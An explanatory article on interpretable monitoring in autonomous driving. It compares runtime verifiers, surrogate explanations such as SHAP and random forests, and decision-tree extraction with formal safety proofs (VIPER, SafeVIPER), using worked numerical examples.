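# Interpretable monitoring of autonomous-driving decisions

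## What is interpretable monitoring?

Interpretable monitoring is a method for making automated driving safer. A model simple enough for people to understand checks the output of a more powerful model that they cannot understand, and raises an alarm if the output looks wrong. The method belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning systems understandable. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) defined the category in a systematic review of the driving research.

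Suppose a car's camera software, a deep neural network, draws a box around part of an image and labels it "person". A second, much smaller network uses only the contents of the box and scores them for a head, arms, a torso, legs and hands. All the scores are low, so the second network assigns the box to another class, and the disagreement triggers an alarm. *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) describes a check of this kind. The error matters because a car that brakes hard for a pedestrian who does not exist may be hit from behind. An engineer can later read the body-part scores to see what triggered the alarm.

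Here the detector is the monitored model and the small network is the verifier. A monitor consists of the verifier, a rule for raising the alarm, and a response to the alarm. The response could be to discard the detection, examine it again, or switch to a fallback, which is a simpler behaviour such as braking to a stop.

### The driving system and its black boxes

Many driving systems consist of separate modules, and *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) lists five. Localization works out where the car is, using satellite positioning, motion sensors and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Perception turns camera images, lidar and radar signals into a list of objects, such as a cyclist twelve metres ahead and to the right. Prediction estimates where each object will go next, such as whether the cyclist will swing out around a parked van. Planning chooses the car's own path,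 and control converts that path into steering, throttle and braking.

Kuznietsov and colleagues treat planning and prediction as one component, and divide planning into levels. Mission planning picks the route. Behaviour planning decides, for example, whether to overtake a cyclist or wait. Motion planning computes a path the car can physically drive without hitting anything. A mistake at any level affects the stages after it, and so does a mistake in perception. If perception misses the cyclist, even a faultless planner can plan a path that hits him.

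The alternative is an end-to-end driving model, a single network that turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands. Its appeal, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is that it avoids having separate modules pursue separate goals. In a modular system, a detector can improve its detection score without helping the planner, and the planner works from a summary that has lost some of the sensor data. Tesla replaced its old code with an end-to-end design, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, although Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, acknowledged that explicit modules had been much easier to debug. Wayve, another developer, also trains a single model for the whole driving task.

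The label "end-to-end" has become rather loose. Many current end-to-end systems keep objects or maps inside them, and Guan and colleagues still count them as end-to-end because training couples every part to the final driving behaviour. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes a design between modular and purely end-to-end. Its parts exchange learned signals, but it also outputs objects and road layout in explicit form, partly so that software can validate safety while the car drives. This explicit output matters for monitoring because a verifier that reasons about gaps and speeds needs them as input, and a network that goes straight from pixels to steering doesn't provide them.

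A deep network in any of these places is a black box. Engineers can inspect all of its parameters, often millions of them, without being able to tell why it labelled a patch of pixels a person. Training adjusts the parameters jointly until the outputs are mostly right, and nothing in the process makes a given parameter stand for "leg" or "wet road". Kuznietsov and colleagues contrast deep networks with the expert systems of early AI, which worked from written symbols and rules, so a person could read their chain of reasoning.

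The usual reason for keeping the black box is that deep networks outperform interpretable models on tasks such as recognising objects in images. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that high-stakes fields should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead, and Kuznietsov and colleagues concede that the trade-off between performance and interpretability may not exist. If Rudin's argument holds for driving, a monitor is second best to an interpretable driving model. A monitor makes most sense where the black box performs better on average and a simpler model can recognise its occasional errors.

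### The 2024 definition

In their review, Kuznietsov and colleagues call an algorithm interpretable by design if "its design reveals the explicit causal relationship between its input(s) and output(s)". They call a system interpretable monitoring if it uses such an algorithm to verify the output of a decision-making algorithm in a way that "ensures safer deployment" of autonomous vehicles.

Many systems have only some of these properties. For example, a planner that drives by readable rules is interpretable, but it makes decisions itself rather than checking another system's. A surrogate model, which imitates a black box to explain it, may help a passenger understand a lane change even if nobody uses it to stop a bad one.

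The interpretable verifier is the part most easily left out of a working monitor. Cheng and colleagues built a learned monitor that takes recent messages from perception, prediction, planning and control and outputs a single number between 0 and 1 for the risk of a collision in the next few seconds. It monitors safety, but it gives no reasoning that a person could follow. Waymo (2026) describes a separate, AI-based layer on board its cars that monitors every path the driving system proposes. This layer counts as a monitor because it is independent of the driving system, but it would be interpretable only if people could also follow how it reaches its verdicts.

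Some of the wording needs a loose reading. "Verify" has to include checks weaker than mathematical proof, since most of the checks in the review compare two answers or compute a risk score. A "decision" has to include a detector's label as well as a choice of manoeuvre, or the pedestrian check would not qualify. "Ensures" is too strong, because Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that a monitor may miss unsafe actions if its interpretable model is too simple, incorrect or biased. It seems fairer to require that the check is meant to make driving safer, and then to measure whether it does.

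Interpretability is also a matter of degree. By the review's standard, a system must be simple enough for "a reasonably experienced user" to understand its output and the causal process behind it. The small network in the pedestrian example partly meets this standard. A person can follow the step from "no head, no arms, no legs" to "not a person", but not the step from pixels to the score for "head", which a deep network still computes.

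### When a monitor checks, with what, and how well

A runtime check happens while the car is driving, before the car acts on an output. If the planner proposes a move into the left lane, the verifier has a fraction of a second to accept or reject it, and must not take computing power away from the driving system. A pre-release check happens offline, before the monitored model goes on the road. Engineers might run a lane-change network through thousands of simulated traffic scenes and use an interpretable model to find out whether it ever moves into an occupied lane. They can take as long as they need, but they cannot try every scene. Cheng and colleagues argue for runtime checks because driving systems meet too many situations to validate exhaustively in advance. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) adds that checking only the situation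 at hand avoids the work of an exhaustive offline analysis. The definition in the 2024 review does not specify when the check happens, though the accompanying diagram shows a runtime check.

The most common verifier for planning is a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a sequence of yes-or-no tests on named quantities. A tree for lane changes might first reject the move if the gap to the car behind in the next lane is under 15 metres. If the gap is longer, the next test might be whether that car is closing at more than 5 metres per second. The path through the tests is the reason for the verdict. Developers can write the tests by hand or let an algorithm learn them from data, but a learned tree can grow too large to interpret. Kuznietsov and colleagues note that a system made entirely of readable parts can still be untraceable if it has too many of them.

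Several methods for images use a saliency map, which shows the input regions that most affected a network's output. One way to make the map is to cover a small patch of the image, run the network again, record how far the score for "stop sign" falls, and repeat this for every patch. If the score depends mostly on the tree behind the sign, the answer is suspect even when it is correct. Saliency maps are weaker evidence than a path through a decision tree. The review describes them as fragile and sometimes unreliable, and warns against assuming that an important region caused the output.

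Two numbers describe how well a monitor works. Precision is the share of alarms that point to a real error, and recall is the share of real errors that raise an alarm:

precision = correct alarms / all alarms

recall = correct alarms / all real errors

Say a detector reports 1,000 pedestrians on a test drive and 50 of the reports are false. The monitor raises 40 alarms, and 30 of them are for false reports. Its precision is 30/40, or 75%, and its recall is 30/50, or 60%.

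Keser and colleagues consider recall more important than precision for safety, because an error that raises no alarm goes unchecked, while low precision mostly leads to unnecessary and perhaps burdensome corrections. They add that even a recall between 0.1 and 0.2 can make a system safer. Whether it does depends on how the system responds to an alarm. In the example, ten alarms flagged real pedestrians. Checking those detections again would do little harm, but deleting them would remove ten pedestrians from the car's representation of the road.

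An interpretable verifier's simplicity may also lower its recall. Time-to-collision, the gap to another vehicle divided by the closing speed, is about as readable as a check can be. A 30-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second leaves three seconds. Cheng and colleagues agree that such indicators are efficient and interpretable, but argue that each fits a particular pattern of conflict and misses dangers that build up across several modules. They tested their learned monitor in simulated highway and city traffic, with false alarms held to 5% of the moments when no collision was coming. Its recall was 37.8 and 29.8 percentage points above that of the strongest rival monitor. This result gives some idea of how much recall a readable verifier might lose, but it covers only one learned monitor in simulation and does not show that every readable verifier would do worse.

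### What the review found

Kuznietsov and colleagues searched the academic databases Scopus, Web of Science and IEEE Xplore between 22 and 26 September 2023. They looked for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined a word for explanation or interpretation, a word for automated driving, and a word beginning with "safe" or "trust". Further terms narrowed the results to perception, planning and prediction, or control. After removing duplicates, they had 256 papers on methods and 17 on general frameworks. They kept the 84 that proposed something concrete, such as an algorithm or a framework, had safety or trust among their motives, and had driving as their main application.

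One paper sorts the methods into five categories: interpretable design, interpretable monitoring, surrogates, auxiliary explanations and interpretable validation. Auxiliary explanations are by-products of running the model, such as a map of where its attention fell. Interpretable validation uses readable algorithms to generate dangerous behaviour by other road users, so that developers can test a car against it before release.

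Interpretable monitoring accounts for 13 papers:

| Part of the driving system | Task | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Traffic sign recognition | 2 |
| Perception | Object detection | 1 |
| Perception | Anomalies in sensor data | 1 |
| Planning and prediction | Choice of action | 3 |
| Planning and prediction | Accident or collision prediction | 3 |
| Planning and prediction | Motion planning | 1 |
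| Planning and prediction | Risk scoring | 1 |
| Planning and prediction | Anomalies across the vehicle | 1 |
| Control | – | 0 |
| End-to-end driving | – | 0 |

Thirteen papers are a small basis for general claims, and some fit the definition better than others. Most of the nine on planning and prediction use decision trees, which fit it easily. Another of the nine, by Karim and colleagues, uses a network to predict accidents from video and adds a heat map of the image regions behind each prediction. The heat map doesn't make the network itself less opaque, so it is doubtful that this verifier is interpretable by design. The review also says the category greatly improves "(perceived)" safety, but none of the 13 papers included a study with users, whose perception is in question.

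The review nonetheless gives monitors a large part in SafeX, the safe and explainable driving system it proposes. Every module has a monitor that reports on its output. In one version, the pedestrian check monitors the object detector and a decision tree monitors the motion planner. SafeX is a concept, however, and the review does not report a test of the combined system.

The two zeros in the table depend on the search terms and the date of the search. The search would have missed a paper on checking planned paths against safety rules unless its title, abstract or keywords also mentioned explanation or interpretation. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) appeared in the December issue of *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems*, more than a year after the search. Monitors for end-to-end planners do exist. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) lists some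 that compare the planned path with the predicted motion of nearby road users and hand control to a fallback when the two conflict.

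## How does a monitor differ from a surrogate explanation?

A monitor and a surrogate differ in the label that engineers train them to predict. They can look alike because both are small, readable models placed beside a black box, and either may be a decision tree.

Suppose a black-box planner decides when to change lanes. To build a surrogate, engineers run the planner on thousands of recorded scenes, note what it chose in each, and train a tree to predict the choice. To build a verifier, they instead label each choice as safe or unsafe. They might get these labels by playing each scene forward in a simulator and looking for collisions, or by asking people to judge. They can train both trees with the same algorithm.

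The measure of success changes with the label. For a surrogate it is fidelity. If b(x) is the black box's output in scene x and s(x) is the surrogate's, then

fidelity = number of scenes in which s(x) = b(x) / number of all scenes

This formula does not measure whether b(x) was a good decision. If the planner makes reckless decisions, the surrogate with the highest fidelity makes them in the same scenes. A verifier needs a standard from outside the black box. For driving networks, Keser (2023) offers plausibility, the degree to which an output fits established domain knowledge or expected behaviour.

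When a surrogate disagrees with the planner, the surrogate has made an error, because engineers trained it to reproduce the planner. A verifier's disagreement with the planner about whether a move is acceptable is useful as an alarm because the planner may be wrong.

A verifier helps only if the labels behind it are sound. Keser and colleagues manually checked more than 50 detections that their monitor had accepted, even though the labels indicated that the detected objects did not exist. Most of these cases resulted from missing, inaccurate or inconsistent labels, and the detector and monitor had often both been right.

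### Fidelity and correctness in numbers

Suppose the planner makes 1,000 decisions and 50 of them are unsafe. A surrogate with 98% fidelity disagrees with it 20 times, and 5 of those disagreements fall on unsafe decisions. A verifier, which engineers trained on safety labels, rejects 60 decisions, and 40 of those are unsafe. The figures are invented, but they show what happens if someone treats each disagreement as an alarm:

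| | Surrogate | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms (disagreements with the planner) | 20 | 60 |
| Alarms on unsafe decisions | 5 | 40 |
| Precision | 5/20 = 25% | 40/60 = 67% |
| Recall | 5/50 = 10% | 40/50 = 80% |
| Agreement with the planner | 98% | 94% |

The surrogate agrees with the planner more often than the verifier does, but it is much worse at flagging unsafe decisions. It misses 45 of them, while the verifier misses 10. The verifier does raise more false alarms, 20 compared with the surrogate's 15.

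The surrogate could not have done well even with luck. Its alarms are its disagreements, so it cannot catch more unsafe decisions than it has disagreements:

highest possible recall = (1 − fidelity) / share of decisions that are unsafe

A surrogate used as a monitor raises an alarm only when it disagrees with the planner. With 98% fidelity and 5% unsafe decisions, it can therefore flag at most 0.02/0.05, or 40%, of the unsafe decisions. Raising fidelity to 99% lowers this limit to 20%, and a perfect surrogate never raises an alarm. A perfect verifier would reject exactly the unsafe decisions, 50 in every 1,000, and so agree with the planner 95% of the time.

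Still, 5 out of 20 is better than chance, since twenty disagreements scattered at random over the 1,000 decisions would hit about one unsafe decision. A surrogate learns the planner's usual pattern, so a one-off error may differ enough from that pattern to show up as a disagreement, but a consistent error will not. If the planner always cuts in too closely in heavy rain, a good surrogate reproduces that behavior as part of the pattern.

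The path through the verifier's tests shows why it rejected the lane change, but not why the planner proposed it. A surrogate is meant to explain the proposal.

### Surrogates in driving: SHAP and random forests

Three of the surrogates in the 2024 review, two for planning and prediction and one for object detection, use the SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) method. Two of the three combine it with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that are each grown from a different random sample of the data and vote on the answer. Forests are usually more accurate than single trees. *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection* (Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer, 2020) compared tree-based models on its own data, and the forest had the highest accuracy, well ahead of the single tree.

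SHAP splits one prediction into a contribution from each input. It takes the Shapley value from game theory, which shares out a payment among players according to what each adds to every possible team. For an input f,

φ(f) = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ M(S with f) − M(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S runs through every set of inputs that leaves out f, and M(S) is the model's prediction when it has only the inputs in S. Say a forest puts the probability of braking at 80% in a certain scene. With no inputs its average prediction is 30%, with the gap to the next car alone it is 70%, and with the closing speed alone it is 50%. Then

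- contribution of the gap = ½ × (70 − 30) + ½ × (80 − 50) = 35 points
- contribution of the closing speed = ½ × (50 − 30) + ½ × (80 − 70) = 15 points

The two add up to 50 points, the difference between the average prediction and this one. Each extra input doubles the number of sets, so the full calculation soon becomes too slow. TreeExplainer is a faster version for tree-based models, and Ponn and colleagues used only such models so they could apply it.

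Cui and colleagues applied SHAP to a network that had learned to follow another car by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes the set-up. The network received five inputs: the distance to the car in front and two velocity components for each car. It chose between slowing down, holding its speed and speeding up, and earned rewards for driving fast, keeping a safe distance and avoiding a collision. According to Kuznietsov and colleagues, Cui's team used SHAP to find the most important inputs and then trained a random forest on them to explain the network's choices.

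None of this checks whether the network drives safely. If the network follows other cars too closely at high speed, a faithful forest will too, and the SHAP values may show that distance had little influence on the decision. An engineer might well find that alarming, but would be relying on their own knowledge of driving, since the forest has no information about what distance is safe.

Such a surrogate may also not explain very well, because a forest is hard to read, which is why people add SHAP to it. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026), on the automated marking of writing, used a forest of 100 trees with up to ten levels of tests. Each tree can have 1,024 endpoints, so the forest can have over 100,000. Under the review's definition, a surrogate must be interpretable by design, and a forest of this size meets that condition only in the loose sense that a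 person could follow any single tree.

The same study is careful about a point that is easy to miss. SHAP values of a forest describe the forest. They carry over to the black box only as far as the forest reproduces it, and so the study did not interpret any SHAP values until it had measured the forest's fidelity on the fifth of the data held back for testing. (Its black box outputs marks on a scale, so the measure was R², the share of the variation in the marks that the forest accounts for, and not the share of identical answers.)

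The explanation also depends on which surrogate is used. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) built many surrogates of one simulation and compared how SHAP ranked the inputs in each. The surrogates fell into two groups, with rankings more similar within each group than between them. One group seemed to consist of models that track overall trends, and the other of models that rely on nearby data points. If this carries over to driving, two teams could explain the same planner with different surrogates and report different reasons for the same lane change.

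Even for a single model, SHAP values can mislead. Ponn and colleagues call SHAP consistent, meaning that an input's value rises when the model changes to rely on it more. Kuznietsov and colleagues use the word differently when they warn that SHAP can give inconsistent explanations compared with other attribution methods. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that any attribution method that is complete (the contributions add up to the prediction minus a baseline, as in the braking example) and linear (the contributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their contributions) can fail to improve on random guessing about how the model behaves. The result holds for moderately rich classes of models, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

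This could happen in the braking example. The 35 points for the gap compare this scene with an average over other scenes, so an engineer can't tell from them whether the probability of braking would go up or down if the gap were one metre shorter. To find out, the engineer can shorten the gap by a metre and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend much the same approach, since repeated runs of the model can beat many complex attribution methods once the question is definite. The theorem shows only that attribution can fail, so SHAP may still be a reasonable source of guesses.

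### Rudin's argument and the reply

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument against explaining black boxes, one that does not depend on the details of SHAP. An explanation with perfect fidelity to the black box would make the black box unnecessary, since people could use the explanation instead. Any explanation worth having beside a black box must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong for one case in ten, and a user who does not know which cases those are cannot rely on it for any of them.

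High fidelity does not solve this, because two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that this model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, and a model built on race could still match many of its outputs. Similarly, a driving surrogate might attribute a planner's braking to the brake lights of the car ahead when the planner responds to closing speed. The two nearly always occur together, so fidelity would stay high until the car followed a vehicle with broken brake lights.

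Some explanations also leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows two nearly identical saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other as evidence for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the image the network used, but not why it gave one label rather than another. A surrogate also gives engineers a second model to troubleshoot if something goes wrong.

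Rudin would replace the black box with an interpretable model. She reports that a three-rule model using age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, and argues that simple models usually do about as well as complex ones when the inputs are structured and meaningful. Cui's car-following task, with five inputs and three possible actions, seems to be such a case. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022) takes this approach, training a small tree with simple linear controllers directly by reinforcement learning instead of first training a network and then imitating it. Camera images are harder, and Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains there, but she thinks designers can build some interpretability into vision networks without losing accuracy.

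The troubleshooting objection to surrogate explanations also applies to monitors, because a monitor is a second model that engineers must test and maintain. The argument for replacing the black box with an interpretable model applies too, wherever an interpretable planner drives as well as the black box. The fidelity objection doesn't apply, because a monitor checks the model's decisions rather than describing the model, and it can be right when the two disagree.

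Defenders of surrogates usually reply that developers can use them to find faults, even if nobody should trust them to justify a particular decision. The study by Ponn and colleagues is a good test of this reply. They ran three object detectors on real street scenes from Boston and Singapore. The scenes contained about 126,000 labelled objects, each described by 22 properties such as distance, occlusion and size in the image. They then trained a forest on 15 of these properties to predict whether a detector would find an object and classify it correctly, and used SHAP to explain individual hits and misses.

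The detectors found none of the smallest objects but almost 90% of larger ones, and an object had to fill at least 200 to 400 pixels before they could detect it. Recall also varied by about 20 percentage points with the direction an object faced. It was lower for objects seen from the side, as pedestrians are when they cross the road. Ponn and colleagues propose turning such findings into test scenarios.

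However, they got these particular results by sorting the objects into groups and counting how many in each group the detectors found, without using the forest. This is the direct approach that Bilodeau and colleagues favour. The forest and SHAP add explanations of single cases, such as which properties made a detector miss a particular person. These explanations are useful for forming hypotheses, but they are weaker support for surrogates than the headline findings suggest.

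Work on controllers also provides some support. In *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback*, Lukina (2023) refers to her group's earlier work, in which decision trees approximated controllers trained by reinforcement learning and revealed safety vulnerabilities in them. I think the reply holds in a limited form.

A surrogate can suggest which scenes to check for a fault, and the developer can then run the real controller on them. If the suggestion is wrong, the developer loses some time. A car on the road has no time for this check when it must act within a fraction of a second.

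### Designs on the boundary

Ponn's forest also shows that the categories can overlap. Kuznietsov and colleagues class it as a surrogate, but it was trained to predict whether the detector was right, as a verifier would be. It still falls short of a monitor because its inputs come from human annotations of the objects actually present, and a moving car has no such annotations. If the detector misses a cyclist, the car has no record of the cyclist's size and distance for a verifier to use.

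Blurring occurs in the other direction as well. For each of the 13 monitoring papers, the review's summary table gives a "mode", meaning the form that the explanation takes. Five papers have the mode "inherent", six have "importance" and two have "surrogate". The label says nothing about what the model learned to predict or what happens when it disagrees, so it cannot settle whether a design is a monitor. The definition can, because it has three ingredients: a verifier that is interpretable by design, a check on another model's output, and the aim of safer deployment. The review admitted only papers with safety or trust among their motives, so the aim hardly separates these eight designs. The other two ingredients do:

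| Design | Mode in the review | Interpretable by design? | Checks another model's output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body-part check on pedestrians (Keser and colleagues) | Surrogate | Partly | Yes |
| Decision tree extracted from a driving policy (Schmidt and colleagues) | Surrogate | Yes, if small enough | Doubtful |
| Comparison of saliency maps for traffic signs (Hacker and Seewig) | Importance | Only the comparison | Yes |
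| Sensor anomaly detector with input contributions (Fang and colleagues) | Importance | Doubtful | No, it checks sensor data |
| Two accident predictors with heat maps | Importance | No | No, they predict from video |
| Two methods that score actions or risk (Chen and colleagues; Nahata and colleagues) | Importance | Yes, where the scorer is a readable tree | Yes, if they score a planner's proposal |

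The pedestrian check's network learned from images in which people had labelled heads, arms and wheels. It does not imitate the detector, so it is not a surrogate in that sense. The tree from the driving policy does imitate a network, but *Can you trust your autonomous car?* (2021) presents it as a policy that drives, whereas Kuznietsov and colleagues describe it as a monitor.

Whether the pedestrian check is interpretable by design depends on whether its concept scores track the concepts they are named after. The check is a concept bottleneck model, a network that first scores human-named concepts and then classifies from those scores alone. Keser and colleagues trained both stages together, and *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that joint training can let information about the final class leak into the concepts. In an example from *Auditing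 Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), if the score for "curved beak" actually follows other signs of the bird's species elsewhere in the image, the second stage learns to use it as evidence for the species. Similarly, a score for "leg" could respond to pavement because pedestrians are often on pavements.

The concept scores in the pedestrian check are between 90% and 95% accurate for each body or car part, but that accuracy does not rule this out. Legs and heads usually appear together, so a network that recognises people in general would score well on both. A better test, which the bird study uses, is to cover the part and see whether its score drops. Keser and colleagues do not report such a test. Without it, "no legs" is a plausible reason for an alarm, but an engineer can't be sure that legs affected the result.

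A surrogate can also become part of a monitor. Lukina proposes approximating a learned controller with a readable model, then using that model to check a stated safety property at runtime and report violations to a human operator. The model must still be faithful to the controller, but the safety property adds a standard for judging whether behavior is correct, which fidelity does not provide. The proposal is a short outline without test results. The monitor would be weakest in scenes where the model and the controller differ, because the controller could violate the property while the model satisfies it.

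## What can an interpretable model show before a controller is released?

Before release, an interpretable model can help engineers prove that a controller obeys a safety rule in every situation they have described, or find a situation in which it breaks the rule. For a black-box controller, the usual method starts from a surrogate and has three steps:

1. Run the controller in a simulator and fit a decision tree to the recorded states and actions.
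2. Translate the tree's branches, the laws of motion and the safety rule into logical formulas.
3. Give the formulas to a solver, a program that searches for values under which the rule fails. The solver either returns such values, called a counterexample, or establishes that none exist.

The result is a proof about the tree. Whether it also holds for the controller is the main difficulty with the method.

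### How VIPER extracts a tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced this approach with an algorithm called VIPER. VIPER starts from a network that has learned a policy by reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

Fitting a tree to a single set of recordings of the network tends to work badly. If the network always stays 40 metres behind other cars, the recordings contain no scenes at 10 metres, so a tree that drifts that close has not learned what to do there. VIPER avoids this with a loop from an older algorithm, DAGGER. As *MAVIPER* (2022) describes it, the current tree controls the system for a while, the network labels every state the tree visited with the action the network would have taken, and a new tree learns from all the labels collected so far. After a set number of rounds,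 VIPER keeps the best tree.

VIPER's own addition is to give more weight to states where a mistake is costly:

weight(s) = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a

V(s) is the expected total future reward when the network drives from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected total if it takes action a first. VIPER weights each state by the difference between V(s) and the lowest Q(s, a). On an open road, V(s) might be 100 points and the worst action might still leave 98, so the weight is 2. Close behind a braking lorry, V(s) might also be 100, but the worst action might leave only 10, so the weight is 90. VIPER therefore samples the second scene 45 times as often as the first when it trains the tree.

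The weighting makes the trees much smaller. For the video game Pong, with positions and speeds as inputs instead of pixels, VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and endpoints) for a perfect score, and DAGGER needed 7,967. Bastani and colleagues also construct a task in which fidelity predicts performance poorly. A policy that matches the network at every step but one receives no reward, and a policy that disagrees at every step but one receives almost the full reward.

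Extraction doesn't always work this well. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that they perform poorly whenever a tree is a poor approximation of the network. For a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues needed a 9,757-node tree, which still earned slightly less reward than the network. Nobody could follow a tree that large as a whole, but they wanted a model that a solver could check, which is a weaker requirement than being understandable to a person.

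### From a branch to a proof

Suppose an extracted tree has this branch: if the gap to the car behind in the next lane is over 30 metres, and that car is closing at under 5 metres per second, change lane. The engineers want to prove that every such lane change leaves at least 6 seconds before a collision if both cars hold their speed. With g for the gap and c for the closing speed, the time to collision is g/c, so the property is g ≥ 6c. (In this form it also covers a car that is not closing at all.)

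The solver looks for values that satisfy the branch and violate the property:

g > 30, c < 5, g < 6c

If c is below 5, then 6c is below 30, so the last condition requires a gap under 30 metres. This contradicts the first condition, so no such values exist and the branch is proved. If the branch had allowed any gap over 20 metres, the solver could have returned g = 21 and c = 4.5, a lane change with only 4.7 seconds to spare. The engineers repeat the check for every branch that ends in a lane change.

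The assumption most likely to fail is constant speed. If the car behind accelerates at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks by 5t + t² metres in t seconds, so a 30-metre gap closes in about 3.5 seconds. If the car that changed lanes has to brake at 6 m/s² straight afterwards, the gap closes in about 2.4 seconds. The proof is still valid for its formulas, but they don't describe traffic in which cars change speed. To keep the 6 seconds when the closing speed c can increase by up to a m/s every second, the branch would need a gap g ≥ 6c + 18a. For a closing speed of 5 m/s and an acceleration of 2 m/s², that is 66 metres, and a car that waits for such gaps will rarely change lanes in busy traffic.

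A controller makes many decisions in a row, so a full proof has to link the formulas for successive moments. Bastani and colleagues did this for a simplified version of Pong in which the opponent is a wall. Their 31-node tree scored perfectly over 50 games, but the solver found a counterexample: when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle may swing back and forth and miss it. They fixed the tree by adding one test at the top that forces a safer move in that region. The solver then proved, in under five seconds, that the tree never loses.

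The proof was weaker for a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, because it covered only the first ten time steps and replaced the equations of motion with a linear approximation.

The reason to check a decision tree instead of a neural network is speed. On the ordinary Pong game, Bastani and colleagues measured how far the inputs could change before the chosen action changed. This took under 3 seconds per game state for the tree. For a network, a specialised tool called Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

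### A lane-change tree with a proof

*Can you trust your autonomous car?* applied this method to driving with an algorithm called SafeVIPER. According to Fraunhofer's *AI framework for autonomous systems*, the controller has to overtake several vehicles, for example on a motorway, and find the best time to change lanes. A network first learns the task by reinforcement learning under a constraint that forces it to keep a safe distance. A decision tree then learns to imitate the network through an extraction procedure designed to preserve safety.

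The team also proved that the resulting policy avoids all catastrophic events, but only for linearised dynamics, which replace the equations of motion with straight-line approximations that are accurate near normal operation. For example, a car moving at a fixed speed v and an angle θ to the lane has a sideways speed of v × sin θ, and the linear version is v × θ. At 3 degrees, as in a gentle lane change, the two differ by less than 0.1%. At 30 degrees, as in a skid, they differ by about 5% and the tyres no longer grip as the equations assume, so this kind of proof is least reliable in emergencies.

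Three of the same four researchers acknowledged this kind of limit in a later paper. In *How to Learn from Risk*, Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues (2022) write that existing methods that are both safe and interpretable, including their own earlier work, rely on simplifications for their guarantees. Their new network estimates the risk and the usefulness of each action separately, so an outside expert can inspect the risk estimate by itself. It is easier to examine than an ordinary network, but it lacks the readable tree.

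*Can you trust your autonomous car?* claims that the tree is safer than the network it learned from, even though the network had been trained for safety. A tree can outperform the network it imitates if its training concentrates on dangerous states, as VIPER's weighting does, or if it smooths out erratic responses. But if the claim is right, the tree handles some scenes safely that the network does not, so the proof for the tree would not hold for the network.

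This also helps to settle whether the design is a monitor, as Kuznietsov and colleagues classify it. Comparing the tree's safety with the network's makes sense only if the tree can drive in the network's place, and when the tree drives, it has no other output to check. The tree is therefore an interpretable replacement for the black box, of the kind Rudin recommends. The design would be a monitor if the network stayed in control and the car used the tree to reject the network's lane changes.

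### Why a proof about the tree may not cover the network

A developer might want to keep the network, perhaps because it drives more smoothly, and offer the tree only as evidence that the network is safe. The proof would then apply to the tree, which does not control the car.

Simplified Pong is an example of how weak this evidence can be. The solver found a counterexample for the tree that did not occur with the original network. Bastani and colleagues add that they cannot know whether the network has other counterexamples. Neither the tree's fault nor the proof obtained after its repair was evidence about the network's faults.

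"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" proves, for a close relative of VIPER, a limit on how much total reward the extracted policy can lose compared with the network. The limit applies to averages over many runs, so the extracted policy could earn almost as much reward as the network and still crash in a rare scene that the network handles safely.

The simplest solution is to use the tree as the controller. Anything engineers prove about the tree then applies to the controller, provided that their model of the road is right. Developers can also skip the network and train a small tree directly. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) reports that such trees are quick to verify and perform at least as well as the methods it compared them with, outperforming them by up to 33% in driving scenarios.

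If the network has to stay, engineers could try to bound how often it disagrees with the tree, but high measured fidelity is not enough. If they compare the two on 10,000 independent scenes and find no disagreement, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At one decision per second, that bound still allows a disagreement about every 55 minutes, and it applies only to traffic like that in the test scenes.

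A proof needs a bound on the difference between the network and the tree that holds in every state. If the controller outputs an acceleration, engineers might show that the network's output always stays within 0.5 m/s² of the tree's, and then prove the safety property with that much error added. A lane change is harder because the car either makes it or doesn't. The engineers would have to show that the network never changes lane where the tree forbids it. That requires analysing the network itself, which they extracted the tree to avoid.

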